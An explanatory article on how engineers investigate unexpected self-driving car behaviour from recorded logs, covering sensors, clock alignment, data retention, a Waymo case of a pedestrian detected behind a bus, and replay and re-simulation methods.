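# Investigating unexpected behaviour in self-driving cars from recorded sensor logs

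## What a self-driving car records

In a self-driving car, an automated driving system (ADS) made up of sensors, computers and software drives instead of a human. During each drive, the ADS writes a log, which is a time-stamped recording of the sensor data, the software's intermediate results, its commands to the brakes and steering, and the messages between the car and the people who run it. Engineers use logs to train and test new software, and to investigate when a car does something they did not expect, such as braking hard on a road that looks empty.

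When a driverless car makes a strange manoeuvre, an investigator has no driver to question. Passengers and bystanders can describe how the car moved, but only the log contains what the sensors measured and what the software computed from it, so the log is usually the main evidence. It is difficult to interpret because the same hard braking can result from a real hazard, a stray reflection, an outdated map, or a wrong answer from a remote human helper.

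### Cameras, lidar and radar

Cameras need light from the scene to record an image. The image can show the text on a sign or the colour of a traffic light, but a single image gives distance only indirectly. Lidar supplies its own light by firing laser pulses, and times the reflections to measure the distance to individual points. Together, these points form a three-dimensional "point cloud". Radar does something similar with radio waves, which pass through rain, fog and dust. The change in the echo's frequency also gives the speed at which an object approaches or recedes.

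Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, uses all three kinds of sensor. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that each covers for weaknesses in the others. The overlap also helps a reviewer judge whether a detection was real. An object that appears in all three recordings is hard to dismiss as noise, while one that appears in only one may be a ghost detection, where the software reports an object that doesn't exist. Reflections are a commonly suspected cause. Waymo (2026) lists a lidar that better avoids distorted point clouds near highly reflective signs among the improvements in its sixth-generation sensors.

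The car also draws on satellite positioning, motion sensors, microphones that pick up sirens, and a detailed map. Waymo treats the map as another input and updates it continuously. Two cars with the same software can therefore behave differently at the same corner a week apart, even in identical traffic.

### One braking event, step by step

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a parked van pulls out 45 m ahead and stops across the lane. Lidar pulses reflect off the van's side, the cameras capture its shape and flashing indicator, and the radar detects the shrinking gap.

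Perception, the task of finding what is around the car, combines these measurements into one entry in a list of objects, which describes the van as a vehicle with a length, a position and a speed. Prediction, the task of forecasting how those objects will move, adds likely paths for the van, perhaps one in which it drives on and one in which it stops. Planning, the task of choosing the car's own path, then selects a steady deceleration of 3 m/s². The software turns that into a brake command, and the wheel-speed sensors record the car slowing down.

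From 15 m/s, that deceleration stops the car in 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 m, which leaves 7.5 m to spare. Every 100 ms of delay anywhere in the chain adds 1.5 m, so a delay of half a second uses up the whole margin. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026), an account of the company's onboard computer, treats the delay "from first pixel to action" as a main design target.

Some systems add a check after planning. In Waymo's cars, a separate validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. A sudden stop may therefore come from that layer, even if the planner had proposed to drive on.

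### The layers of a log

Each of these steps leaves a layer in the log, and reviewers use the layers for different questions.

| Layer | Questions it helps a reviewer settle |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Was there anything to detect, and from what moment? |
| Detected objects | Did perception find it, in the right place and with the right label? |
| Predicted paths | Where did the software expect it to go? |
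| Planned path | What movement did planning choose, and did a later check overrule it? |
| Commands and vehicle response | What did the software request, and did the brakes and steering deliver it? |
| Remote-assistance messages | Did a person elsewhere send information or advice, and when did it arrive? |
| Software and map version | Which program and which map produced all of this, and can engineers run them again? |

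The messages can change how a reviewer explains an event. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who give driverless cars information or advice from elsewhere: "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, an agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A reviewer without the messages would have looked for a fault in perception or planning. The agent's answer is the obvious place to start, but it doesn't fully explain the event, because the software still acted on it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies' use of such staff, quotes Waymo's assurance that its system can reject their suggestions.

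Answering other questions requires the inner layers. In Santa Monica, also in January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked and struck a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB gives the car's speed, the braking, the point of impact and the directions a remote agent later sent for moving to the kerb. Those facts establish the course of the collision, but to find out whether the car could have braked sooner, a reviewer also needs to know when the student first appears in the raw data and when the student enters the list of objects.

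### Aligning the clocks

Comparing recordings from different sensors requires synchronised clocks. If the camera's clock and the lidar's clock differ by 100 ms while the car is travelling at 15 m/s, the car's position will be misaligned by 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 m between the two recordings. A parked van then appears at two positions, and a reviewer may mistake the timing fault for a perception fault.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *The Matter of Time*, calculated how much timing error object detection can tolerate. They took the box that the software draws around a vehicle from camera data and the box it draws from lidar data, and divided the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. For a vehicle 4.09 m long and an offset of *d* metres along its length, this ratio is (4.09 − *d*) / (4.09 + *d*). It falls to one half when *d* is a third of the length, about 1.36 m. Dividing that offset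 by speed gives the published tolerances of 136 ms at 10 m/s and 68 ms at 20 m/s. At 15 m/s the limit is about 91 ms, so the 100 ms error above exceeds it.

Position estimates are more sensitive to timing errors. In one recording, a 40 ms timing mismatch between the camera and the motion sensor produced position errors of up to 10 m.

Better clocks are part of the remedy. Liu and colleagues first synchronised their vehicles with the Network Time Protocol, which ordinary computers use, and found variations of up to 20 ms between sensors. A car moving at 15 m/s travels 30 cm in that time. The Precision Time Protocol reduced the variation to about 0.1 ms, or 1.5 mm of travel. If an application stamps an image on arrival, the time stamp also includes a variable transmission delay, so Liu and colleagues stamp data as it enters the computer, or inside the sensor where possible. Even careful schemes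 need checking. The research car behind *OmniHD-Scenes* (2024), a public collection of driving data, takes its time from satellites, distributes it from a master clock and triggers six cameras with shared pulses, but the team still verified and corrected the result by hand.

A lidar making ten sweeps per second takes 100 ms to complete each one, so a car travelling at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m between the first point and the last. The *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020) describes the usual correction, in which software shifts the points forwards or backwards according to the car's own motion so that they all match a single time stamp. This does not correct for the motion of other objects, so a cyclist who crosses during the sweep still appears slightly smeared.

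Clocks outside the car cause the largest errors. Liu and colleagues describe a case where two roadside units timed the same vehicle with clocks that disagreed by 849 ms, so its speed was calculated as 2.34 m/s instead of 6.30 m/s. Remote assistance creates a similar but smaller timing problem. The companies that answered Senator Markey's office reported average one-way delays of 100 ms to 300 ms, with Waymo reporting 150 ms for agents in the United States and 250 ms for agents abroad. To judge an agent's answer, a reviewer has to know which image was on the agent's screen at the time, and that image is older than the reply by at least the delay.

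### What the car keeps and what it discards

Self-driving cars produce too much sensor data for anyone to keep all of it. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Analysis of Storage Requirement for Autonomous Vehicles*, measured the output of a research car with three lidars and seven cameras. The main lidar produced 60 MB per second and each camera about 11.5 MB. The total was 167 MB per second, or 14.4 TB over 24 hours. A current robotaxi probably produces more, since the research car had no radar and its cameras took only five images per second. Waymo's latest system has 13 cameras, and the company describes a 17-megapixel imager. If all 13 use it, one uncompressed image from each comes to about 221 MB in total at one byte per pixel, more than all the research car's sensors produced in a second.

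Data volume varies widely between layers. The internal network that carries wheel speed, brake status, steering and control messages accounted for 0.22 MB per second, roughly 0.13% of the total, so commands take little storage. Raw sensor data takes far more, but a reviewer needs it to check whether there was anything on the road to detect.

The common compromise is to save data only when triggered by a notable event, such as an impact or hard braking. The recorder holds the most recent data in a buffer and, when triggered, saves a window from before and after the event. At the research car's rate, a 30-second window takes up 5 GB. Conventional crash recorders, which the law requires in some vehicles, save far less. *Smart Black Box 2.0* (2021) reports that when memory runs out, ordinary event recorders more often stop recording and lose the newest data than overwrite the oldest. *The Smart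 Black Box* (Yao and Atkins, 2019) proposes a recorder that scores each stretch of data for its value and discards the lowest-scoring first. A fleet-management system can also send triggers to the vehicles, as described in *Systems and techniques for prioritizing collection and offload of autonomous vehicle data* (Niu and Gaikaiwari, 2025), a patent assigned to General Motors' Cruise subsidiary.

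A trigger saves only the kinds of events that someone anticipated. If a car passes a pedestrian it never detected, without braking or making contact, a hard-braking rule won't fire, and neither will a near-miss rule that relies on the car's own list of objects. The saved events are therefore a biased sample, which affects any estimate of how often something happens. The recording window can also start too late to include the misjudgement that led to the event.

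Compression also loses information. *AVS* (Wang, He and Shi, 2025) describes an onboard storage system that divides space into cubes 20 cm wide and keeps one averaged lidar point per cube. This cut storage to about 24% of the original, and a standard program could still work out the car's route as accurately as before. The result is good for mapping, but it does not establish that a reviewer could still recognise a child's arm at 40 m. The system also drops camera images that resemble the previous one. To compare images, it shrinks each to as little as 32 × 32 grey pixels and computes a 64-bit fingerprint. At that size a distant pedestrian may occupy less than one pixel, so the system could drop the first image that shows the pedestrian.

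The recorder can also cause gaps in the log. Wang and colleagues note that standard robotics recording formats often drop data when several fast sensors write at once. An image missing from the log may therefore still have reached the driving software.

There are few published figures on how long companies keep this data. Data Center Frontier's *Rolling Zettabytes* cites an older industry forecast that cars would upload about 2% of their video as an audit trail for accidents and incidents. Waymo (2026) lists investigations, disputes and safety concerns in its privacy policy as reasons for keeping personal data, but sets no fixed period.

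### Modular and end-to-end designs

The description so far assumes a modular system, in which separate programs handle perception, prediction and planning, and each passes on a result that a person can inspect. An end-to-end system is one neural network that takes in raw sensor data and outputs driving commands. Its only intermediate results are the network's internal numbers. Engineers can save those numbers, but they cannot simply read "van, 45 m ahead" in them.

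Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that build end-to-end systems. The approach is attractive because good driving is hard to write down as rules. Tesla scrapped its older code after finding that it could not easily codify human values, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo objects that engineers struggle to understand how a pure end-to-end system reaches a decision. Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, since strict safety standards favour the company with the longest record. Even so, it seems right that an end-to-end system's logs contain fewer readable results, which gives a reviewer fewer places to look for the fault.

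Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that engineers can train as a whole and that still outputs objects and road elements in readable form. Its parts also exchange embeddings, long lists of numbers that people can't read directly, so something may influence the car's path without appearing in the object list. EMMA, a Waymo research model, outputs objects and paths side by side. If a pedestrian appears in EMMA's object list, the reviewer learns that the network could detect the pedestrian, but not whether the detection caused the car to brake.

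### The order of a review

Engineers reviewing a log first have to find the event. A crash or a passenger's complaint comes with a time and place, but most odd behaviour has to be searched for. Applied Intuition (2022), which sells software for this work, recommends running a more powerful perception model over the log afterwards and looking for disagreements with the one in the car. A person then decides which model was right. Engineers can also train a model to predict the next moment of a recording and pick out the moments it predicts worst. These moments are unusual, but the car did not necessarily do anything wrong. Waymo uses a "Critic", an AI model that flags poor driving in logs. Because the Critic derives from the same underlying model as the driving software, the two may have the same weaknesses.

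Next the reviewer aligns the clocks, including those of any remote agent or roadside camera, and establishes what each time stamp marks. A reviewer who does this later may base an explanation on a delay that never happened.

The reviewer then checks the layers in order for the first one that departs from expectation. Suppose the lidar points clearly outline the van, but the van appears in the object list only half a second later. Prediction and planning will also be late, but that is no reason to suspect a fault in either. If the van is listed on time but its predicted path keeps it parked, the reviewer examines prediction instead. The first departure shows where the problem began but not why, since perception can be late because of a dirty lens, an overloaded computer or a weakness in the model.

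A reviewer needs rival explanations, each with consequences that can be checked against the log. Suppose a car brakes hard on a street where its passengers noticed nothing. If a person stood in shadow, lidar and radar should both contain reflections at that spot, and the reflections should move as a person moves. If the cause was a ghost detection, often only one sensor will have recorded the object. If the map was outdated, the object list would be empty, and other cars with the same map version should brake at the same place. If the validation layer blocked a path, the log would contain the rejected path just before the brake command. When two explanations fit the recording equally well, engineers have to rerun the software on the recorded data, with the suspected cause present and with it removed.

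## A pedestrian detected behind a bus

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-CEO, has described a log containing a detection that he at first refused to believe. The fullest public account is his interview on the Cheeky Pint podcast, *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo*, published on 24 March 2026.

A Waymo car was waiting at a red light in San Francisco. A bus on the cross street drove past and stopped, partly blocking the car's lane. When the light turned green, the car began to edge around the bus. The software then reported a pedestrian on the far side of the bus. The car slowed and steered a little wider. A pedestrian emerged, and the car drove on.

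Nobody was hurt, and nothing in the outcome called for an investigation, but it was unclear how the software could have detected a pedestrian behind the bus. Dolgov said "we don't see through stuff". Passengers and window reflections kept the cameras from seeing clearly through the bus, and radar should not pass through a large metal box. He suspected noise or a coincidence. His eventual explanation was that the car's "peripheral LiDARs bounced under the bus" and picked up a faint, noisy reflection from the person's moving feet. The software used that reflection to identify a likely pedestrian and predict where the person would go.

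Dolgov gives the review's conclusion but not the steps that led to it. His phrase "emerges from the bus" is also ambiguous, since the pedestrian could have walked out from behind the bus or just got off it. A passenger's feet would have been on the road for only a moment, while a person already standing there might have been visible before the bus arrived.

### The line of sight under the bus

Whether a lidar can detect feet behind a bus depends mainly on how high the lidar is mounted. In an illustrative case, the near side of the bus is 3 m from the sensor, the bus is 2.5 m wide, and its underside is 0.35 m above a flat road. These figures are not measurements from the San Francisco event.

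For a sensor mounted higher than the underside, the highest ray that gets through just clears the bottom edge of the near side and continues downwards. If the sensor is at height *h*, the underside at height *c* and the bus at distance *d*, the ray's height at distance *x* is

*y* = *h* − (*h* − *c*) × *x* / *d*.

With a sensor 0.5 m above the road, the ray drops 0.15 m over the first 3 m, or 5 cm per metre. It is about 0.23 m above the road at the far side of the bus, 5.5 m away, and 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15 m above it at 7 m, which is roughly ankle height. A person standing there, 1.5 m behind the bus, would be hidden from the ankles up.

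A roof sensor at 2 m has no such view, because its ray has to drop 1.65 m over the first 3 m to pass under the same edge and so meets the road about 3.6 m away, still under the bus. The low sensors are therefore the plausible source. Dolgov's "peripheral" lidars are presumably the ones that Waymo (2020) calls perimeter lidars, which detect obstacles directly in front of the car.

A car edging around a bus could also lose sight of the feet as it gets closer. At 1 m from the bus, the ray from the 0.5 m sensor meets the road after 3.3 m, just short of the far side at 3.5 m. Wheels block some directions, and a bus that lowers itself at a stop leaves a smaller gap.

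Ground clearance matters just as much. If the bus were an SUV 2 m wide and 0.2 m off the ground, the ray from the same sensor would meet the road exactly at the SUV's far side. Waymo (2026) states that in the Santa Monica collision its car detected the student "as soon as they began to emerge" from behind a tall SUV, and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. That account mentions no earlier detection of feet. Without the positions of the car, the SUV and the student, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether there was a line of sight under the SUV.

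Even with a clear line of sight, the lidar can measure very little of the person. Suppose its scan lines are 0.4° apart and the points along each line are 0.2° apart. In the bus example, the visible strip at 7 m covers 1.2° from top to bottom, enough for about three scan lines. A shoe 10 cm across would return about four points on each line, or about 12 in total. An unobstructed adult at the same distance would return roughly 700.

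Movement makes up for some of this. A person walking at 1.4 m/s keeps each foot on the ground about 60% of the time and moves it forward during the other 40%. The moving foot therefore averages 1.4 / 0.4 = 3.5 m/s, or 35 cm between sweeps at ten sweeps per second, and then stays still for several sweeps while the other foot moves. A dozen points in one sweep could be almost anything, but this alternation is fairly distinctive over a second or so because litter and exhaust fumes rarely move that way.

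### Direct and reflected paths

Dolgov's word "bounced" leaves the light's path unclear, because every lidar measurement involves a bounce off the target. He may have meant only that the pulses went under the bus, hit the pedestrian's feet and came straight back, or he may have meant that they reflected off the road on the way.

The two paths would look different in the raw data. A lidar computes each point's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. If the pulse first reflects off a wet, mirror-like road, the computed point lies below the road surface, where a mirror image would be. In the illustrative case, a pulse that leaves the sensor 0.5 m above the road, reflects off the road 3.2 m away and just clears the far bottom edge of the bus would hit a leg 7 m away at a height of 0.58 m. The lidar would record that point 0.58 m below the road. A direct measurement of a foot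 would appear between the road surface and ankle height.

This affects how much engineers could rely on the ability. A direct view needs a low sensor and a gap under the bus, so it should also work with other buses of similar dimensions. A reflection off the road also needs a suitable surface. Dry asphalt scatters most of the light, so the same car might detect feet after rain and miss them once the road dries.

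### How reflections create ghosts

Reflections can also make a person appear where nobody is standing. If a pulse bounces off the shiny side of the bus to a pedestrian and returns the same way, the lidar measures the length of the whole path but calculates the position as if the path were straight. The pedestrian then appears as far behind the side of the bus as the real person stands in front of it.

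In the example, a person 4 m in front of the bus's near side would appear 4 m beyond that side, which is 1.5 m behind the bus. The sensor is 3 m from the bus, so the real person would be 1 m farther from the bus than the sensor is, perhaps on the pavement, and far enough ahead that the car would not block the light. The ghost would have feet and would walk when the person walked.

Such reflections affect radar more than lidar. In *The Radar Ghost Dataset*, Kraus and colleagues (2021) attribute this to radar's longer wavelength, which makes more surfaces in a street act as flat mirrors. Automotive radar at 77 GHz has a wavelength of about 3.9 mm, roughly 4,000 times that of a common automotive lidar, so a wall that scatters laser light can reflect radar like a mirror. The team labelled ghost detections by hand so that researchers could train and test software to separate them from direct ones.

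The same physics can help a car detect people it has no direct view of. *Seeing Around Street Corners* (Scheiner, Kraus and colleagues, 2020) used house fronts and parked cars as radar mirrors. If the position of the reflecting wall is known, software can calculate a person's real position from the mirrored one. The change in the echo's frequency helps to distinguish moving people from the still background, and the team trained a neural network to detect and track them over a sequence of measurements. They chose radar because optical methods use diffuse indirect reflections, which weaken with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance leaves a sixteenth of the signal.

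In *Infrastructure-free NLoS Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Cars*, Naser and colleagues (2019) instead analysed camera images for slight changes of light on the ground, such as the shadow or glow that precedes a vehicle around a corner. Their system classified scenes correctly about 70% of the time on average. In night-time tests, it detected a hidden approaching car earlier than the test car's forward-facing lidar did. An accuracy of 70% would be a poor reason to brake hard, but it might justify slowing slightly.

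These experiments make it physically plausible to detect a pedestrian behind a bus, but they don't show that this happened in San Francisco. Both teams built software specifically to use indirect signals, whereas Dolgov describes an ability he had not expected his system to have.

### Rival explanations

The car may have detected the pedestrian before the bus arrived, which is the most serious alternative to the explanation that it detected their feet under the bus. The car had been waiting at a red light and may have had an open view across the junction until then. If the pedestrian was already standing there, the software could have recorded the person and kept the entry after the bus blocked the view. Waymo (2021) describes this ability for vehicles: when a car disappears behind a truck that it is overtaking, the software considers that the car may still be there before changing lanes.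 The same tracking applied to a pedestrian would produce a detection behind the bus without any measurement under it. That would still be useful, but it would not help with a person the sensors had never detected, such as a passenger stepping off the bus.

The software might also predict that people will be near buses. *Detecting Potentially Occluded Objects for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a patent document, describes software programmed to make this kind of prediction at crosswalks. The software divides the crosswalk into segments and creates a set of possible hidden pedestrians, each with a segment and a speed. It updates their positions over time and compares them with the segments that the sensors can observe. A neural network could learn to make similar predictions from examples, without anyone programming it to. The car would then slow down near many stopped buses, and sometimes a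 pedestrian would happen to emerge.

A detection can also depend on both expectation and measurement. Suppose a faint cluster of points is 20 times as likely when a person is present as when nobody is. If one stopped bus in ten has a person behind it, the cluster raises the probability that someone is there from 10% to about 69%. On a road where the initial probability is one in a thousand, the same cluster raises it only to about 2%. Dolgov's account, in which a very noisy reflection was "enough for the AI models", is compatible with a large contribution from context. Finding points under the bus is therefore not enough to show that they were the main reason for the detection.

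A more ordinary possibility is that a sensor had a view past the end of the bus. Waymo's 2020 description of its hardware mentions peripheral cameras that let the car "peek around a truck" ahead. The car's viewpoint changed as it edged forward, so a shoulder or a bag could have come into view before the whole person did. Dolgov's statement that the pedestrian was not visible in the camera data counts against this, though his explanation focuses on the view through the windows.

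The review display can also mislead, because a model that engineers run over the log after the drive can use later images. It can trace the pedestrian's path backwards from the moment they emerge and draw a box behind the bus at a time when the car had detected nothing. The car slowed and steered wider before the pedestrian appeared, but a cautious planner might do the same for any bus blocking part of its lane. The reaction is therefore evidence of a detection only if the planning data link it to the pedestrian.

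The log could separate these explanations as follows.

| Explanation | Layer to check | Expected finding |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar measured the feet directly | Raw lidar | Points between the road and ankle height, moving in steps, before the pedestrian enters the object list |
| Lidar measured the legs by way of the road | Raw lidar | Similar movement, but with points below the road surface |
| A ghost happened to fit | Raw lidar and object list | Points that mirror a person elsewhere, or that drift like exhaust |
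| The software carried an earlier sighting forward | Object list over time | The same entry, with the same identity number, from before the bus blocked the view |
| The software expected a person there | Raw data, object list and predictions | A pedestrian or a precaution with no matching points, and similar ones at other buses |
| A sensor had a view past the end of the bus | Raw camera and lidar data | Part of the person visible beyond the bus at the time of detection |
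| A later model added the label | Object list written during the drive | No pedestrian there until the person emerged |

Agreement between sensors is of little use here, although it is normally a good test for ghost detections. Waymo's 2021 handbook gives the example of a stop sign in a camera image that lidar helps to identify as a reflection in a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus. Behind a real bus, the cameras and radar would probably detect no one whether or not a person was there, so the lack of a matching detection can't show that the pedestrian was a ghost.

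The pedestrian's later path is more informative. If the first detection showed a person walking forwards at 1.4 m/s, the person should be about 2.8 m further on two seconds later. A reviewer can compare that prediction with where and when the pedestrian came into plain view. A random reflection would be unlikely to produce a close match in position, direction and timing. A match would not rule out an earlier sighting, because a person seen earlier and tracked well would match too.

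The way Waymo combines its sensors makes it harder to tell which one led to a detection. In the Cheeky Pint interview, Dolgov explains that each kind of sensor has its own encoder, a network that turns measurements into internal numbers, and that the encoders feed a joint view of the scene. Because the system doesn't interpret each sensor's data separately and then compare the results, the log may contain lidar points and a pedestrian but no record of a pedestrian detected by lidar alone. To establish that the points caused the detection, engineers would have to remove them and run the software again.

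Dolgov also credits the system's intermediate representation, its structured description of objects and roads, with improving all parts of the model. He thinks the bus case would be very difficult, though not impossible, for a black box trained only to imitate recorded driving. He may be right, but the event doesn't test this, since no such black box was tried in the same situation.

### The public record

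Dolgov says he believes he has shown video of the event in talks, and two sources describe similar footage. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports on a presentation that Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard engineering, gave seven months before the podcast. One video showed a woman about to walk around a stopped bus into the path of a Waymo car. This could be the same event. According to the article, lidar picked up people about to enter the road when the cameras had not, but it is unclear whether this applies to the woman at the bus. In a Hacker News discussion that includes a comment by moktonar, another user links to a Reddit video described as "detects foot movement from under the bus". Neither description gives a date or junction that would link the footage to Dolgov's log.

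Waymo's other examples are easier to interpret. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) describes a talk in which Dolgov showed a pedestrian in a Phoenix dust storm and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. In both cases, the camera images were almost useless, while the lidar showed the people clearly. These cases support the use of lidar in dust and darkness, but they provide little evidence about whether software can reliably recognise a person from a few points around the feet.

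A video alone would show the order of events in the bus incident, and perhaps when a box appeared on the screen, but not when the software created that box or which measurements contributed to it. To determine that, outside reviewers would need the log, including the raw lidar points, the object list as the car recorded it, and the mounting height of the sensors. Dolgov says that the software is largely the same on Waymo's newer vehicles, whose sensors are very different, but sharing software does not guarantee that those sensors have the same line of sight under a bus.

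The public account doesn't include a log, or a test in which engineers removed the lidar points from under the bus. It also gives no false-alarm rate, so nobody outside Waymo can tell how often the same software has reported a pedestrian behind a bus when there wasn't one.

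## Replaying a recorded drive

Before engineers can test whether the lidar points under the bus caused the pedestrian detection, they have to reproduce the detection by replaying the unaltered log. "Replay" can mean viewing the log, feeding it to the software that was in the car, feeding it to newer software, or using it as the starting point for a simulated drive.

### Viewing and open-loop replay

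Engineers view a log in a program that displays the camera images, lidar points, object list and planned path on one timeline. They can then see what the car computed and when, for example that the planning software issued a braking command 200 ms after a van entered the object list. They can't see anything the car didn't save. Perception software usually discards many weak candidate objects, and if the log holds only the final list, engineers can't tell from it whether the software almost detected the van earlier or had no trace of it.

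Open-loop replay through the same software can recover those values. Engineers load the program and map versions named in the log, feed in the raw sensor data in time order, and save every intermediate result. The software computes new commands, but the car doesn't carry them out, so its position stays as recorded. If the van again enters the object list half a second late, the cause is probably in the perception model or its input. If the van now appears on time, engineers should look for conditions that the replay did not copy, such as an overloaded computer. Even an exact match doesn't show which part of the input mattered.

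In open-loop replay through new software, engineers give two versions the same input and compare the results. For perception, they can grade both against hand-labelled objects. *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022) describes this practice at Waymo, which automatically simulates millions of logged miles with each candidate release and uses other programs to search the results for relevant cases because nobody could inspect them all.

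This procedure is much less useful for testing planning. Suppose a new planner steers 5 cm too far left at every step. Open-loop replay returns the car to its recorded path before each new decision, so the error never accumulates. *RealEngine* (2025) reports that, in a simulator built from recorded scenes, the same driving programs scored lower, to varying degrees, when their own decisions moved the car.

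### When a safety driver brakes

During testing, a safety driver often sits behind the wheel and takes over if the car seems about to make a mistake. Engineers call this a disengagement, and they want to know what the car would have done by itself. Applied Intuition's *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* (2021) uses the example of a car approaching the end of a traffic jam. The figures below are illustrative.

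The car is travelling at 15 m/s, and its front bumper is 45 m from the last vehicle in a stationary queue. The software has not started to brake. The safety driver brakes at 5 m/s² and stops the car in 3 s, over a distance of 22.5 m. Would the software have stopped the car in time?

Open-loop replay cannot answer this. One second after the driver takes over, the recorded car has slowed to 10 m/s and has 32.5 m left. Stopping in that distance takes only 10² / (2 × 32.5) ≈ 1.5 m/s², so the replayed software may well plan to brake gently. Without the driver's braking, the car would have been at 15 m/s with 30 m left, and would have needed 15² / (2 × 30) = 3.75 m/s². The recorded data include the effect of the driver's braking, so the further the replay runs, the less of the original problem remains for the software to solve.

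Closed-loop re-simulation removes the driver's braking from the replay. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes Waymo's version. The simulation starts with the recorded sensor data and the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement. The driving software plans a movement, and a model of the vehicle calculates where that would take the car a fraction of a second later. The simulator adjusts the input to match the new position, and the software plans again.

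The software version used in a replay affects how the result should be interpreted. Schwall and colleagues used the version that had been in the car, because later versions incorporated lessons from the same disengagements. The vehicle model also needs checking. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo uses closed-course tests to check that simulated hard braking matches the real car's.

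Suppose the software in the re-simulation waits one second and then brakes at 4 m/s². The car travels 15 m before braking and 28.1 m while braking, and stops 1.9 m short of the queue. By then it is more than 20 m from where the real car stopped, and much of its input no longer comes directly from the recording, so the result may not show that the safety driver's intervention was unnecessary.

### Measuring divergence

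Divergence is the distance between the simulated car and the recorded car at the same moment. If the simulated position at time *t* is (*x*ₛ, *y*ₛ) and the recorded position is (*x*ᵣ, *y*ᵣ), then

*D*(*t*) = √[(*x*ₛ − *x*ᵣ)² + (*y*ₛ − *y*ᵣ)²].

In the example, both cars stay in the same lane, so the divergence is simply the difference between the distances they have travelled.

| Time after takeover | Recorded car has travelled | Simulated car has travelled | Divergence | Simulated distance to the queue |
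|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 45 m |
| 1 s | 12.5 m | 15 m | 2.5 m | 30 m |
| 2 s | 20 m | 28 m | 8 m | 17 m |
| 3 s | 22.5 m | 37 m | 14.5 m | 8 m |
| 4.75 s | 22.5 m | 43.1 m | 20.6 m | 1.9 m |

*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), a driving simulator from Waymo, calculates the same distance and averages it over all time steps. The average is useful for comparing programs over thousands of runs but can mislead in a single investigation. A run that stays within 10 cm of the recording for nine seconds and is 10 m away for the tenth has an average distance of only about 1 m. A reviewer needs the whole curve of distance over time to see how much of the run happened before the input became unreliable.

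The simulator can easily correct some of the planner's input. Two seconds after the takeover, the log lists the last vehicle in the queue as 25 m ahead of the recorded car. The simulated car is 8 m further on, so the simulator changes the distance to 17 m before passing it to the planner. Applied Intuition describes a method that first runs perception open-loop on the recorded sensor data, then runs planning closed-loop on the corrected positions.

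The correction applies only to objects that perception detected from the recorded path. It cannot add a pedestrian who would have come into view 8 m further on, or remove one whom a parked van would have hidden. Engineers cannot correct a camera image just by shifting it either, because a camera 8 m further forward would have recorded different sides of the surrounding vehicles. In Dolgov's bus case, if the re-simulated car took a different path around the bus, engineers could not tell from the recorded lidar points whether the feet would still have been detectable.

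The direction of the divergence also matters, so it is useful to measure divergence along the road and across it separately. If a car is 3 m ahead of its recorded position, the real car may have reached that spot a moment later, so the log may still contain a view of the buildings and kerbs from there. If it is 3 m to the side, the real car probably never recorded the view from there.

No single limit suits every system, but engineers can check how much divergence the simulator produces on its own. Applied Intuition recommends re-simulating parts of the log with no disengagement, where the simulated car should stay close to the recorded one. If the two drift 2 m apart in one second during ordinary driving, the 2.5 m in the table's second row is little evidence of a different decision.

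### Road users that do not react

Other road users in the log responded to what the real car did. Suppose that, in the example, a driver in the next lane sees the gap in front of the stopped test car and moves into it. Three seconds after the takeover, this vehicle occupies the lane from 30 m to 34.5 m. The simulated car is 4.5 m long and its front bumper is at 37 m, so it occupies the lane from 32.5 m to 37 m, and the simulator reports a collision. But the gap existed only because the safety driver had braked hard, and the other driver would probably not have moved into an occupied space.

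Schwall and colleagues describe the opposite intervention. The software starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but the safety driver judges that the pedestrian won't cross and resumes the original speed, so the car behind never has to slow down. In the re-simulation, the software brakes and the recorded car behind drives into the simulated one.

Waymo therefore treats an overlap as a possible collision and runs the simulation again, replacing the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would try to avoid a crash. Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements, and 29 simulated contacts over the 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers in 2019. These counts depend on the reaction times in the models, since braking a few tenths of a second later can turn a near miss into a contact. The models also produced only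 one response to each situation, although real drivers vary. Waymo calls the simulations "informative, but not definitive", which seems fair, particularly since they cover only the first few seconds after a disengagement.

In a simpler model, available in Waymax, a simulated vehicle follows its recorded path but adjusts its speed to the vehicle directly ahead. This prevents many false rear-end collisions, but it would not fully solve the merging example, because the other driver would still head for the occupied lane.

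Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much other vehicles' reactions matter, using *AETHER*, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from logs. They ran four end-to-end driving programs through the same 656 episodes with replayed traffic and with traffic that brakes for vehicles in its way. With the braking traffic, collisions that were not the driving program's fault fell from 195 to 9. Collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

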